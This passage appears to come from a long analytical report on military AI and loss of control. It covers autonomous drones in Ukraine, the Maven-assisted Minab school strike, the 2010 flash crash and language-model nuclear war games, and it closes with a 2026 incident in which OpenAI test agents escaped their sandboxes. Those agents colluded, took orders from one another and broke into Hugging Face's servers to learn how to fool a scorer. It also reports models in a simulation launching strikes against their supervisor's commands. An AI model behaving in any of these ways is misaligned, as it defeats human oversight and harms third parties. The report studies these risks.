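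A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have covered a Kargu attacking soldiers on foot, though perhaps not one attacking their trucks. Enforcing the ban would have been hard, because the same drone can attack autonomously or under an operator's control. If UN investigators could not show in a year which mode had been used, treaty inspectors would probably struggle too.

### The last 500 metres in Ukraine

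Drone pilots in Ukraine steer by a video signal, which both armies jam. If a jammer cuts the signal after a pilot has marked a lorry as the target, the pilot can no longer steer an ordinary drone to it. A drone with a recognition module keeps the image of the lorry, tracks it and finishes the attack. Mother Jones reports that AI takes control of many drones in the war for the last 500 metres. Ukrainian start-ups sell recognition modules as add-ons for cheap drones, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, a summary of New York Times reporting.

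A person has chosen the target in these attacks, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. But the pilot loses the chance to call off the strike. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres, enough time for a bus to pull up beside the target. Gunners have always accepted a similar loss, because they cannot recall a shell after firing it.

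The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington research group, found that in mid-2025 drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify the target and adapt the software to unfamiliar surroundings. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded by a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. In August the New York Times reported that no person had made the final choice of target.

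The operators did choose the petrol station, according to the Ukrainian officials and drone experts behind that report. Meduza's summary of it, *NYT* (2026), says the drone then flew a programmed course, checking the ground against stored images of the terrain, and was meant to pick its own final target on arrival. Its makers had trained it to recognise propane tanks, but it never reached them. The Insider adds that it failed to get round a building near the station and blew up there.

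The evidence for autonomy is good but one-sided. Investigators found no antenna for talking to an operator, and the group of about six drones sent out no radio signals. An unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer held the terrain images and code listing the kinds of target the software could recognise. The code is the main evidence, because a missile flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna for talking to an operator either. Only Ukrainian experts have described that code. The reporters photographed the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the module in the pictures was its own, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three.

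Other press accounts conflict with this one, and with one another, on whether a person still decides:

- After the first quarter of 2026 The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, which draws on a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, stated that full autonomy did not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield.
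- Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* cites a CSIS report of April 2026 for nearly the opposite view. It describes the V2U, a Russian drone that can select targets and coordinate with dozens of others.
- In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says that Ukraine's own Hornet drone can "independently select its target" once it is over Russian-held territory.
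- Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe the Zaporizhzhia deaths are the first that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.
- Nearly three months after that, WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR, described AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as "still controlled remotely by humans".

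The accounts differ partly because of their dates, since the drones changed quickly. NPR's statement is true of most drones, because both armies have so far used machine vision on a large scale only for the final approach, but it cannot be true of a drone with no antenna. More fundamentally, the accounts disagree about what counts as choosing a target. At Zaporizhzhia, a person chose the target if it was the petrol station, but the software was supposed to choose it if it was a propane tank. The delegates in Geneva were arguing about cases like this one when they debated whether to add "identify" to "select and engage".

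It is hard to blame the deaths mainly on the software, because a drone that worked perfectly would have blown up propane tanks at a petrol station, and the people there might well have died anyway. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not have applied, because this drone's targets were the tanks. The ICRC's proposal to restrict all other autonomous weapons to military objectives would have applied, but presumably it would have helped only if Russia had obeyed it.

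The war in Ukraine does support the competition claim. Each army jams the other's radio links, so each has an incentive to build drones that work without them. Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, and no deaths from those tests are publicly known. Either army could return to radio-controlled drones at any time, but it would lose more drones to jamming if it did so alone.

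### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The early death counts were the highest. In March, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead. Business Day's *UN body investigating fatal strike on Iranian girls school* (2026) reported that Iranian officials had told the UN that month that 168 children had died. Iranian state media added 14 adults, for a total of 182.

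Later counts are lower. The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported in September that more than 150 people had died, about 120 of them children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Pentagon investigators put the number of children killed at 123. Airwars (2026), a group that checks reports of civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead and 95 wounded as of 8 October. These figures are consistent and are the best available. They may not be fully independent, however, because The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* attributes the mission's numbers to Iranian officials.

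The Maven Smart System is a decision-support system made by the American company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 with Google as a partner. According to Democracy Now!, Google left after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a letter of protest, and Palantir took over. Maven combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence in one program, where staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits it with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what they could have struck before.

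Most of the errors behind the Minab school strike occurred before anyone opened Maven. The site had once been part of a compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, but over the years the school gained its own walls, entrances, playground and sports markings, all visible from space. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The database continued to list the site as military. Officers at Central Command, which ran the war, then worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a preliminary inquiry described in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026).

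In September, Bloomberg reported on AI's role, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. According to Hindustan Times' summary, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, President Trump's order for an overwhelming assault cut the time for finalising targets, and the Pentagon had reduced the staff who work on protecting civilians. Some people at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. It has since built tools that re-check the intelligence behind each target.

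Staff can prepare targets in advance and many teams work at once, so an average of one strike every 86 seconds, or 1,000 targets in a day, is little evidence of how long anyone spent checking the school. The pace also fell. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or roughly 340 a day.

Even diligent, intelligent officers can come to trust a machine's proposals too much. Suppose that 99 of every 100 proposed targets are sound. An officer who approves all of them without looking will be right 99% of the time, and little in the job will show that the checking has stopped. Over 1,000 targets, the same officer will approve ten strikes on the wrong place. Checking carefully takes time on every target but catches an error on only one in a hundred, and commanders who want 1,000 strikes by morning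 will notice the delay.

Accounts from other officials suggest that people ignored the software rather than trusting it too much. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had repeatedly warned users to re-verify the old intelligence, and that people ignored the warnings for "expediency". The two explanations could both be true if different people were at fault, or if the warnings appeared in a different program from the one that people trusted. If CNN's sources are right, though, the software worked as it should have, and hurry explains the mistake better than too much trust in the software.

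Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues against blaming AI at all. Analysts can compare new satellite pictures with old ones, but it is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison, and reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Anthropic's Claude, which was part of Maven, apparently had no decisive role. However, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the claim that Maven recommended the school as a target. Hindustan Times's longer summary of Bloomberg's story does not include this, so the claim needs better support. David Petraeus, a retired general, was giving his belief, not a finding. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, and the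 people describing it to reporters may have their own reasons to prefer one culprit to another.

The UN mission's explanation of the strike did not involve AI. It found that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and had not adequately verified it. This differs from the outdated-database account, but both could be true if planners believed that the commander was in a building their records listed as a barracks. The mission called the school clearly identifiable and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It called the failure "more than mere negligence" because American forces had acted "recklessly", aware of a substantial risk of hitting something civilian. Recklessness does not require purpose, so this finding does not conflict with Trump's statement in June that "nobody" purposefully attacked the school.

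That finding makes Minab a weaker example of people losing control to machines. It fits the critics' complaint about blame, since the charge of recklessness is against a government that set the pace, cut the staff and fired the missiles. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have saved the children either, because the Tomahawks flew to coordinates that officers had approved, and the treaty proposals don't cover software like Maven.

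### How much the failures have in common

Two of the defects in these cases could support the shared-failure claim.

Software trained on some conditions does badly in others. Pentagon data published in 2024 and quoted by Air Force Times showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time. In the same article, Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, says that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told NPR that autonomous weapons may not pick up the signals that distinguish a surrendering soldier from one who is fighting. AI safety researchers also expect systems to behave unpredictably in conditions their training did not cover.

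But the same is true of a car's pedestrian detector or a spam filter, so the resemblance reflects machine learning in general more than any path from drones to uncontrollable AI. It also doesn't apply to Minab, the worst of the three cases, where nothing depended on how Maven recognised objects. The record was wrong, and a clerk using it with a paper map could have sent the missiles to the same place.

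The resemblance is closer in how people oversee the machines. Staff at Central Command had to approve many proposals quickly, with little means of checking the basis for them. Many plans for keeping advanced AI under control also depend on a person approving what the system proposes, and if Bloomberg's officials are right, Minab is a warning that such approval can provide little control. Connecting the databases, restoring the staff and acting on the alerts would probably have saved the school, but these fixes would do less against a system trying to get its proposals approved, since it could choose what the reviewers saw. People weakened the oversight in this case, and nothing suggests that Maven selected information to get its proposals approved.

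None of the three machines had an aim of its own in the sense that worries AI safety researchers, and none resisted correction. The Zaporizhzhia drone did meet the usual definition of loss of control for a few minutes, because it missed and its operators could not correct it, but a stray artillery shell meets that definition too. The office assistant that deleted the archive is a different case, because it carried on after the staff tried to stop it. Nobody tried to stop the drone, which had no way to receive or refuse an order. Its operators could have fitted an antenna, or decided not to launch any more drones the next day.

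A defender of the claim could reply that aims come in degrees. The drone headed for propane tanks because it was trained to, and an advanced system would likewise pursue whatever its training produced. This is partly right, but from the available descriptions, the drone only steers towards an image it was trained to recognise. The instrumental convergence thesis assumes a system that can work out which intermediate goals would serve its aim, and improving the drone's detection of propane tanks would bring it no closer to doing that. The strong form of the shared-failure claim therefore fails in these cases, leaving the weaker point that people oversee fast, opaque software badly.

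That weaker point may matter more for the pathway claim. An officer who has stopped checking targets would approve one from a faulty database, and would also approve one inserted by a system with its own aims. Maven's users gave it no authority to fire, but if they approved targets as automatically as the officials in Bloomberg's report describe, the difference between Maven and a system with that authority was smaller than the rules implied.

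## Escalation at machine speed in markets and war games

The planners who approved the strike on the school at Minab were in a hurry, but they could still have stopped to check. If two automated forces responded to each other within seconds, their officers would have no time to do so. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists "flash wars" among the dangers that analysts expect from military AI, and warns that the speed of autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict without anyone intending it. No flash war has happened, and the idea takes its name and much of its evidence from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about 20 minutes.

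### The crash of 6 May 2010

The official account of the 2010 flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American futures and shares. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary.

Prices were already falling that day, partly because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is in effect a bet on the combined share price of 500 large American companies. The company used a crude program set to keep its sales at 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, at any price.

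Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and began selling them at 2:41. Trading volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster, although buyers who meant to keep the contracts had not yet absorbed the earlier ones. By 2:45 the high-frequency firms were largely trading with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The price fell 1.7% in those seconds and more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The fund's program sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, a sale that had once taken the same company over five hours using a mixture of people and programs.

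At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, a pause that nobody watching a screen could have timed reliably. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

Pauses helped less in the market for individual shares. Many firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the prices were real. So many stopped at once that some shares were left without buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed.

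Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech giving an SEC official's own views, says the firms told investigators they paused because they could not tell whether they were seeing a real collapse or bad data, and did not want to trade in either case. At one point Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23%, and so few people would buy that the loss reached 36% before the shares recovered. Berman compares the firms' separate pauses to a stadium where half the crowd is standing and half is sitting, so that many people can't see. Regulators have since introduced a rule that stops all trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes.

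The cause of the crash is disputed. Euromoney's *Hot potato may be a red herring* reported that the findings did not convince everyone in trading. One objection is that the fund's program sold about 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts after the pause, while the price was rising. Berman replies that the order did its damage indirectly, by changing how other firms' programs behaved. He also rejects the theory that high-frequency traders started the selling, though he finds that they "did ride that wave down". If he is right, the crash shows that automated systems can speed up a fall in an already nervous market, but not that they can start one on a calm day. The flash war argument doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because armed forces would mostly meet in a crisis.

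War also lacks the institutions that contained the damage. The exchange could stop both buyers and sellers and cancel the worst trades, but no one can halt both armies or undo the deaths. A side that stopped its own systems would have to trust the enemy to do the same. Finding out what had happened would also be harder. Berman's colleagues needed three months to assemble the data on share trading, with the firms cooperating, while a government under fire might have minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked on purpose.

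### Predictable to its owner, unpredictable to its enemy

Regulators could rewrite the rules after the crash because nobody in the market wanted another one. Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute founder who called autonomous weapons an early test for AGI, expects rivalry to push armed forces in the opposite direction. Armed forces want weapons that they can predict but their enemies cannot, and he thinks these aims conflict.

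Suppose a navy programs its patrol drones to turn home whenever a radar has tracked them for three seconds. The navy knows exactly what its drones will do, but after a few encounters so does the enemy, who can clear the area by switching on a radar. If the navy then lets the software improvise, the enemy can no longer predict the drones, but the navy also has trouble predicting them. Each side also tries to make its weapons observe, decide and act faster than the other's. Aguirre concludes that the weapons will react to one another in ways nobody foresaw, too fast for people to intervene. He adds that armed forces would see any built-in restraint as a weakness the enemy could exploit.

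The conflict isn't always so stark. A weapon could vary its movements to surprise an enemy while keeping to limits its owner knows, such as never firing first. But an enemy can exploit some limits. If it learns that the drones never fire near a hospital, it can park its launchers beside one. Soldiers who obey the law of war already face this problem, and armies have not generally decided to drop those limits. So Aguirre's argument shows that competition puts pressure on limits, and how far each side would loosen them depends on how much it fears losing.

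The danger of such an exchange can depend on whether the replies get stronger or weaker, as well as on their speed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that two systems answer each other with one reply every second and a person steps in after 60 seconds. If each reply is 10% stronger than the last, the force grows about 300-fold (1.1^60) in that time. If each reply is 10% weaker, the last has less than a five-hundredth of the force of the first, so the exchange has almost died out before the person steps in.

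If the systems instead reply once an hour, again with 10% more force each time, the force still grows 300-fold after 60 hours, but people have had 60 chances to stop it. The response rule therefore determines whether the conflict grows, while speed removes the chance to intervene. Intervening sooner helps a lot when the conflict is growing. With one reply per second, the force after 30 seconds is only about 17 times the original.

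A single cautious government could in principle damp the whole exchange. If one side always replies with 10% more force and the other with 10% less, each pair of replies multiplies the force by 0.99, and after a minute it has fallen by about a quarter. But the cautious government's forces would always give the softer reply, a disadvantage that Aguirre expects armed forces to refuse.

Real forces would also run out of weapons. A unit with 50 drones that began by sending one would not have enough left for the reply due after 42 seconds. If its software can use only drones, the worst outcome is the loss of many drones, but if it can also use missiles, the escalation may continue. The pathway claim therefore applies to a flash war too.

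### Language models as national leaders

The flash crash is evidence about speed. War games provide some evidence about the response rule, though the older ones are better evidence of what experts feared than of what machines do. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a report by the think tank RAND, used a war game to study how autonomous systems might change deterrence between states. According to a summary on the bookseller Bookbot's page for the report, it concluded that decisions by machines can lead to inadvertent escalation, for reasons that include speed, the differences between machine and human understanding, and people's inexperience with the systems. The RAND team recommended playing more scenarios, which is sensible because one game can reveal a possibility but can't show how likely it is.

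Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) later had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for a country in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons, and another model generated the consequences. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) summarise the results in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. All five models showed statistically significant escalation at the start, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Peaceful moves were still more common than escalation, and most of the models produced violent or nuclear moves only as rare outliers. Even rare outliers matter, because a government that acted on one could start a nuclear war.

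The newest of these experiments, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in pairs as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

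On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. The actions ranged over a 30-option ladder, from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to all-out nuclear war. The models saw the options described in words, without numbers to rank them. Payne also included an accident rule, under which any nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into a more extreme one. Only the model whose action went wrong learned that it was an accident.

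Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, exploded in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side escalated to threatening a strategic strike, meaning one against the enemy's homeland. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when losing badly. When a model took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. By the illustrative calculation, the replies did not shrink nearly often enough for the exchanges to die out.

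All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It happened three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 twice chose something less, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Some of the paper's footnotes describe these two cases as GPT-5.2's choice, but the main text is explicit that they were not. In one of them, the model had described its intended strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Payne reasonably takes the accidents as a lesson in how war escapes its planners, but he built them into the game, so they illustrate the danger without showing how often real commands would go wrong.

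The games differed greatly depending on which models were playing. In a scenario about protecting an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns. GPT-5.2 and Claude stopped well below that level, after 19 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling (alerts and shows of force), even though one side was slowly losing territory. All three pairs faced the same crisis under the same rules, so the differences are good evidence that the response rule matters and varies from model to model.

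GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline, and it lost every one it played against another model. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use every time and won 75%. Payne suspects that its caution came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, and that a looming defeat could override it. He accepts that outsiders cannot confirm this, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training. A tester who had tried only the games without deadlines would have judged GPT-5.2 the safest of the three. This is a fair example of the shared-failure claim, since AI safety researchers worry that a system may behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. Maven's target recognition, which failed in bad weather, had a simpler version of the same fault.

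The games also undermine the idea that one side could damp an exchange by showing restraint. The calculation behind that idea assumed that each side scales its reply to the last blow. According to Payne, GPT-5.2's rivals escalated because they predicted it would not hit back. If a mild reply leads the other side to strike harder, restraint by one side can worsen the escalation.

### What the games leave out

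Payne's scoring rules reward escalation. After each turn, the side that chose the higher rung gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a side that gains enough territory wins outright. Nuclear combat wears down both sides' forces, but no model had to govern a country after its cities were destroyed. A model that uses a nuclear weapon in this game may therefore be playing well rather than showing indifference to loss. The lack of concessions is also less surprising because conceding loses territory.

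The wording of the prompts matters too. The Soviet-like leader's profile described him as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk, and at least one scenario included the line "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage. Payne answers that every model played both leaders and that the same text produced very different behaviour, so the prompts did not dictate the results. This supports the comparison between the models better than it supports the 95% figure, because a prompt can push every model towards using nuclear weapons and still leave room for some to go further than others.

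The evidence on deadlines has a similar weakness. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, including ones about regime survival and fear of a first strike, so the higher stakes may explain some of the change in GPT-5.2's behavior. Running each scenario both with and without a time limit would be an easy way to test this. Payne also concedes that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings firmly and that newer models would soon replace the three in the study, as they have.

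No people played these games, so nobody knows how officers would have behaved under the same rules. Payne reports that an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. It found the models significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how researchers framed the scenario. History is also a weak baseline. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but Payne points out that the historical record is short and that the crises people study ended without nuclear use.

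The most basic limit of these war games as evidence for the flash war argument is that nothing in them happened quickly. The two models moved simultaneously, and each turn ended only when both had decided, so neither was at a disadvantage if it took longer. The flash war argument combines the speed of the market crash with the violence of the war games, and no public experiment described so far tests that combination.

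### Who decides on a nuclear launch

Payne observes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and some governments have promised not to do so. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a person involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. A year later, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, without the support of the United States or Russia.

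None of these promises is binding as a treaty would be. A later administration can rewrite a posture review, the statement by Biden and Xi included no way to verify it, and General Assembly resolutions are recommendations. Even so, the promises are evidence against the simplest fear, that software will launch the missiles itself. Governments also have their own reasons to keep that decision, since few leaders want to hand over a choice that could destroy their country.

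The promises concern the decision to launch, and much can go wrong before it. As RAND (2020) notes, an AI with no connection to the launchers could still advise people on escalation. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American programme to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces, in which AI sorts incoming information to speed up commanders' decisions. The programme also aims to include nuclear command and communications. A president could keep every promise and still base the decision on a picture that software had put together in a hurry and that advisers had stopped questioning. The officers who approved the target at Minab also had the formal power to refuse it.

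The promises don't cover what happens after a launch either. RAND also discusses Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone. A submarine in the Arctic would release it, presumably after an American first strike, and it would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour, avoiding defences by itself because communicating underwater is so hard. At that speed, 6,000 kilometres would take 60 hours. A person would have ordered the launch, as the pledges require, but might then be unable to call the drone back for two and a half days. People can therefore lose the power to correct a weapon even without the speed of a flash war.

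The pressure for fast decisions depends partly on the weapons each side owns. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the effect of AI on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, meaning a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government with missile submarines that the enemy can't find can wait to see whether a doubtful warning is true. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has a strong reason to use software to respond faster. The paper adds that people may come to rely on AI less blindly as they gain experience with it. That is plausible for systems officers use every day, but they would have much less chance to learn from nuclear crises.

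### Accident or loss of control

Strategists distinguish accidental escalation, which begins with something nobody meant to do, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately without realising that the other side will see the act as a step towards war. A missile launch caused by a software fault would be accidental, while a flash war between weapons that all followed their rules would be mostly inadvertent. Both kinds of escalation are older than AI, and historians have long described the slide into the First World War in similar terms.

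In a flash war, governments would lose control of the conflict, but this would not be loss of control in the AI safety sense unless the machines also escaped correction. If both governments ordered a halt after 20 seconds and the weapons obeyed, the war would be a terrible accident. It would still be an accident if the order arrived too late, and a faster channel for the order would have helped. The AI safety problem would begin if the weapons received the order and kept fighting. The fund's selling program of May 2010 followed its owner's instructions, and it did not resist when the exchange stopped the whole market.

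Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues, in a 2025 study of 12 newer models, found that some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands, and that better reasoning did not reduce the risk. This finding supports the shared-failure claim better than anything in the flash crash. However, it comes from a text-based role-play, where a model may give more weight to its assigned mission than to the instruction, and a military command would presumably not rely on a text instruction that the model could ignore to make it hold fire. The deception in Payne's games is weaker evidence. Claude regularly went further than it had announced, but it was deceiving an opponent in a game that allowed bluffing, and nothing in the paper suggests that it misled the researcher.

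The remedies depend on whether the machines obey. If they do, pauses, fixed limits, slower replies and keeping automated systems away from larger weapons would help against a flash war. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not cover fights between machines, or the models in the war games, which act as advisers or fictional presidents. If the machines might not obey, the first task is to find out whether they will before anyone connects them to weapons.

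This evidence supports the competition claim most, because even governments that want to slow their weapons down have a reason not to go first. They would probably need an agreement with the enemy, which would be hard to verify because no instrument can yet measure how another country's software will respond to an attack. By contrast, Fujimoto and Benz recall that American inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside by measuring the neutrons each gave off.

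## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI learned of its part in the attack only a week after it ended. The attack involved no weapon and injured nobody, but it is much closer to what AI safety researchers mean by loss of control than the drones in Ukraine or the strike on Minab are.

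### A hacking test that many agents could not pass

OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can hack. Each agent receives software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, the "flag". Retrieving the flag any other way counts as failure. According to an OpenAI technical report from August 2026, each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it off the internet. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products.

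Many of the tasks probably had no solution. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents starting on 7 July, all meant to work alone. About 1,200 discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal service, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95%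 of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

Some agents also reached the internet. On 10 July one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and posted them for the others. By the next day agents were inside Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 eventually took part. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. They went from limited access on one server to administrator-level control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

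### What the agents wanted

Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out a shortcut to the flags. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would examine the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

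METR had software classify the reasons that 100 agents wrote down as they joined the attack. The software found interest in the scorer in 97 cases, in shared infrastructure or credentials more generally in 66, and in helping the other agents in 21. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely.

Soon after the attack, Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents may not have thought they were cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may be right, but METR's later reading of the agents' reasoning contradicts Fortune's suggestion. One agent noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in.

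A few agents refused, and others set inconsistent limits. One asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (tricking a person into granting access), although they would have sent it from a computer that agents had broken into. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human about what was happening, but none did.

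The agents also took orders from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the second agent had no more right to attack Hugging Face than the first.

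OpenAI traces much of this behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which reinforced the habit. This sort of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI had also rewarded agents for working together through an official tool, and it thinks they generalised this to unapproved channels.

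The attack is evidence for part of the instrumental convergence thesis, because agents with different tasks went after the same resources and access. However, their training had rewarded similar behaviour, so the attack doesn't show that almost any intelligent system would do the same. People also often take the thesis to predict that systems will avoid being switched off, but several agents accepted experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others.

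METR's findings also depend partly on AI, because the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. They could not rule out that a model which had joined the attack was misleading them about it, though they saw no specific case of this. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions and could remove confidential material, though METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

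### Who stopped them

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR could not establish why, though it suspects some outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later, without knowing who was responsible.

Meanwhile, agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July they gained full control of a research cluster, which set off an alert. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, contacted Hugging Face and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

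OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and disabled the test. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model and its derivatives, but four days later it found another version still running. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August.

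### The case that this was a badly secured test

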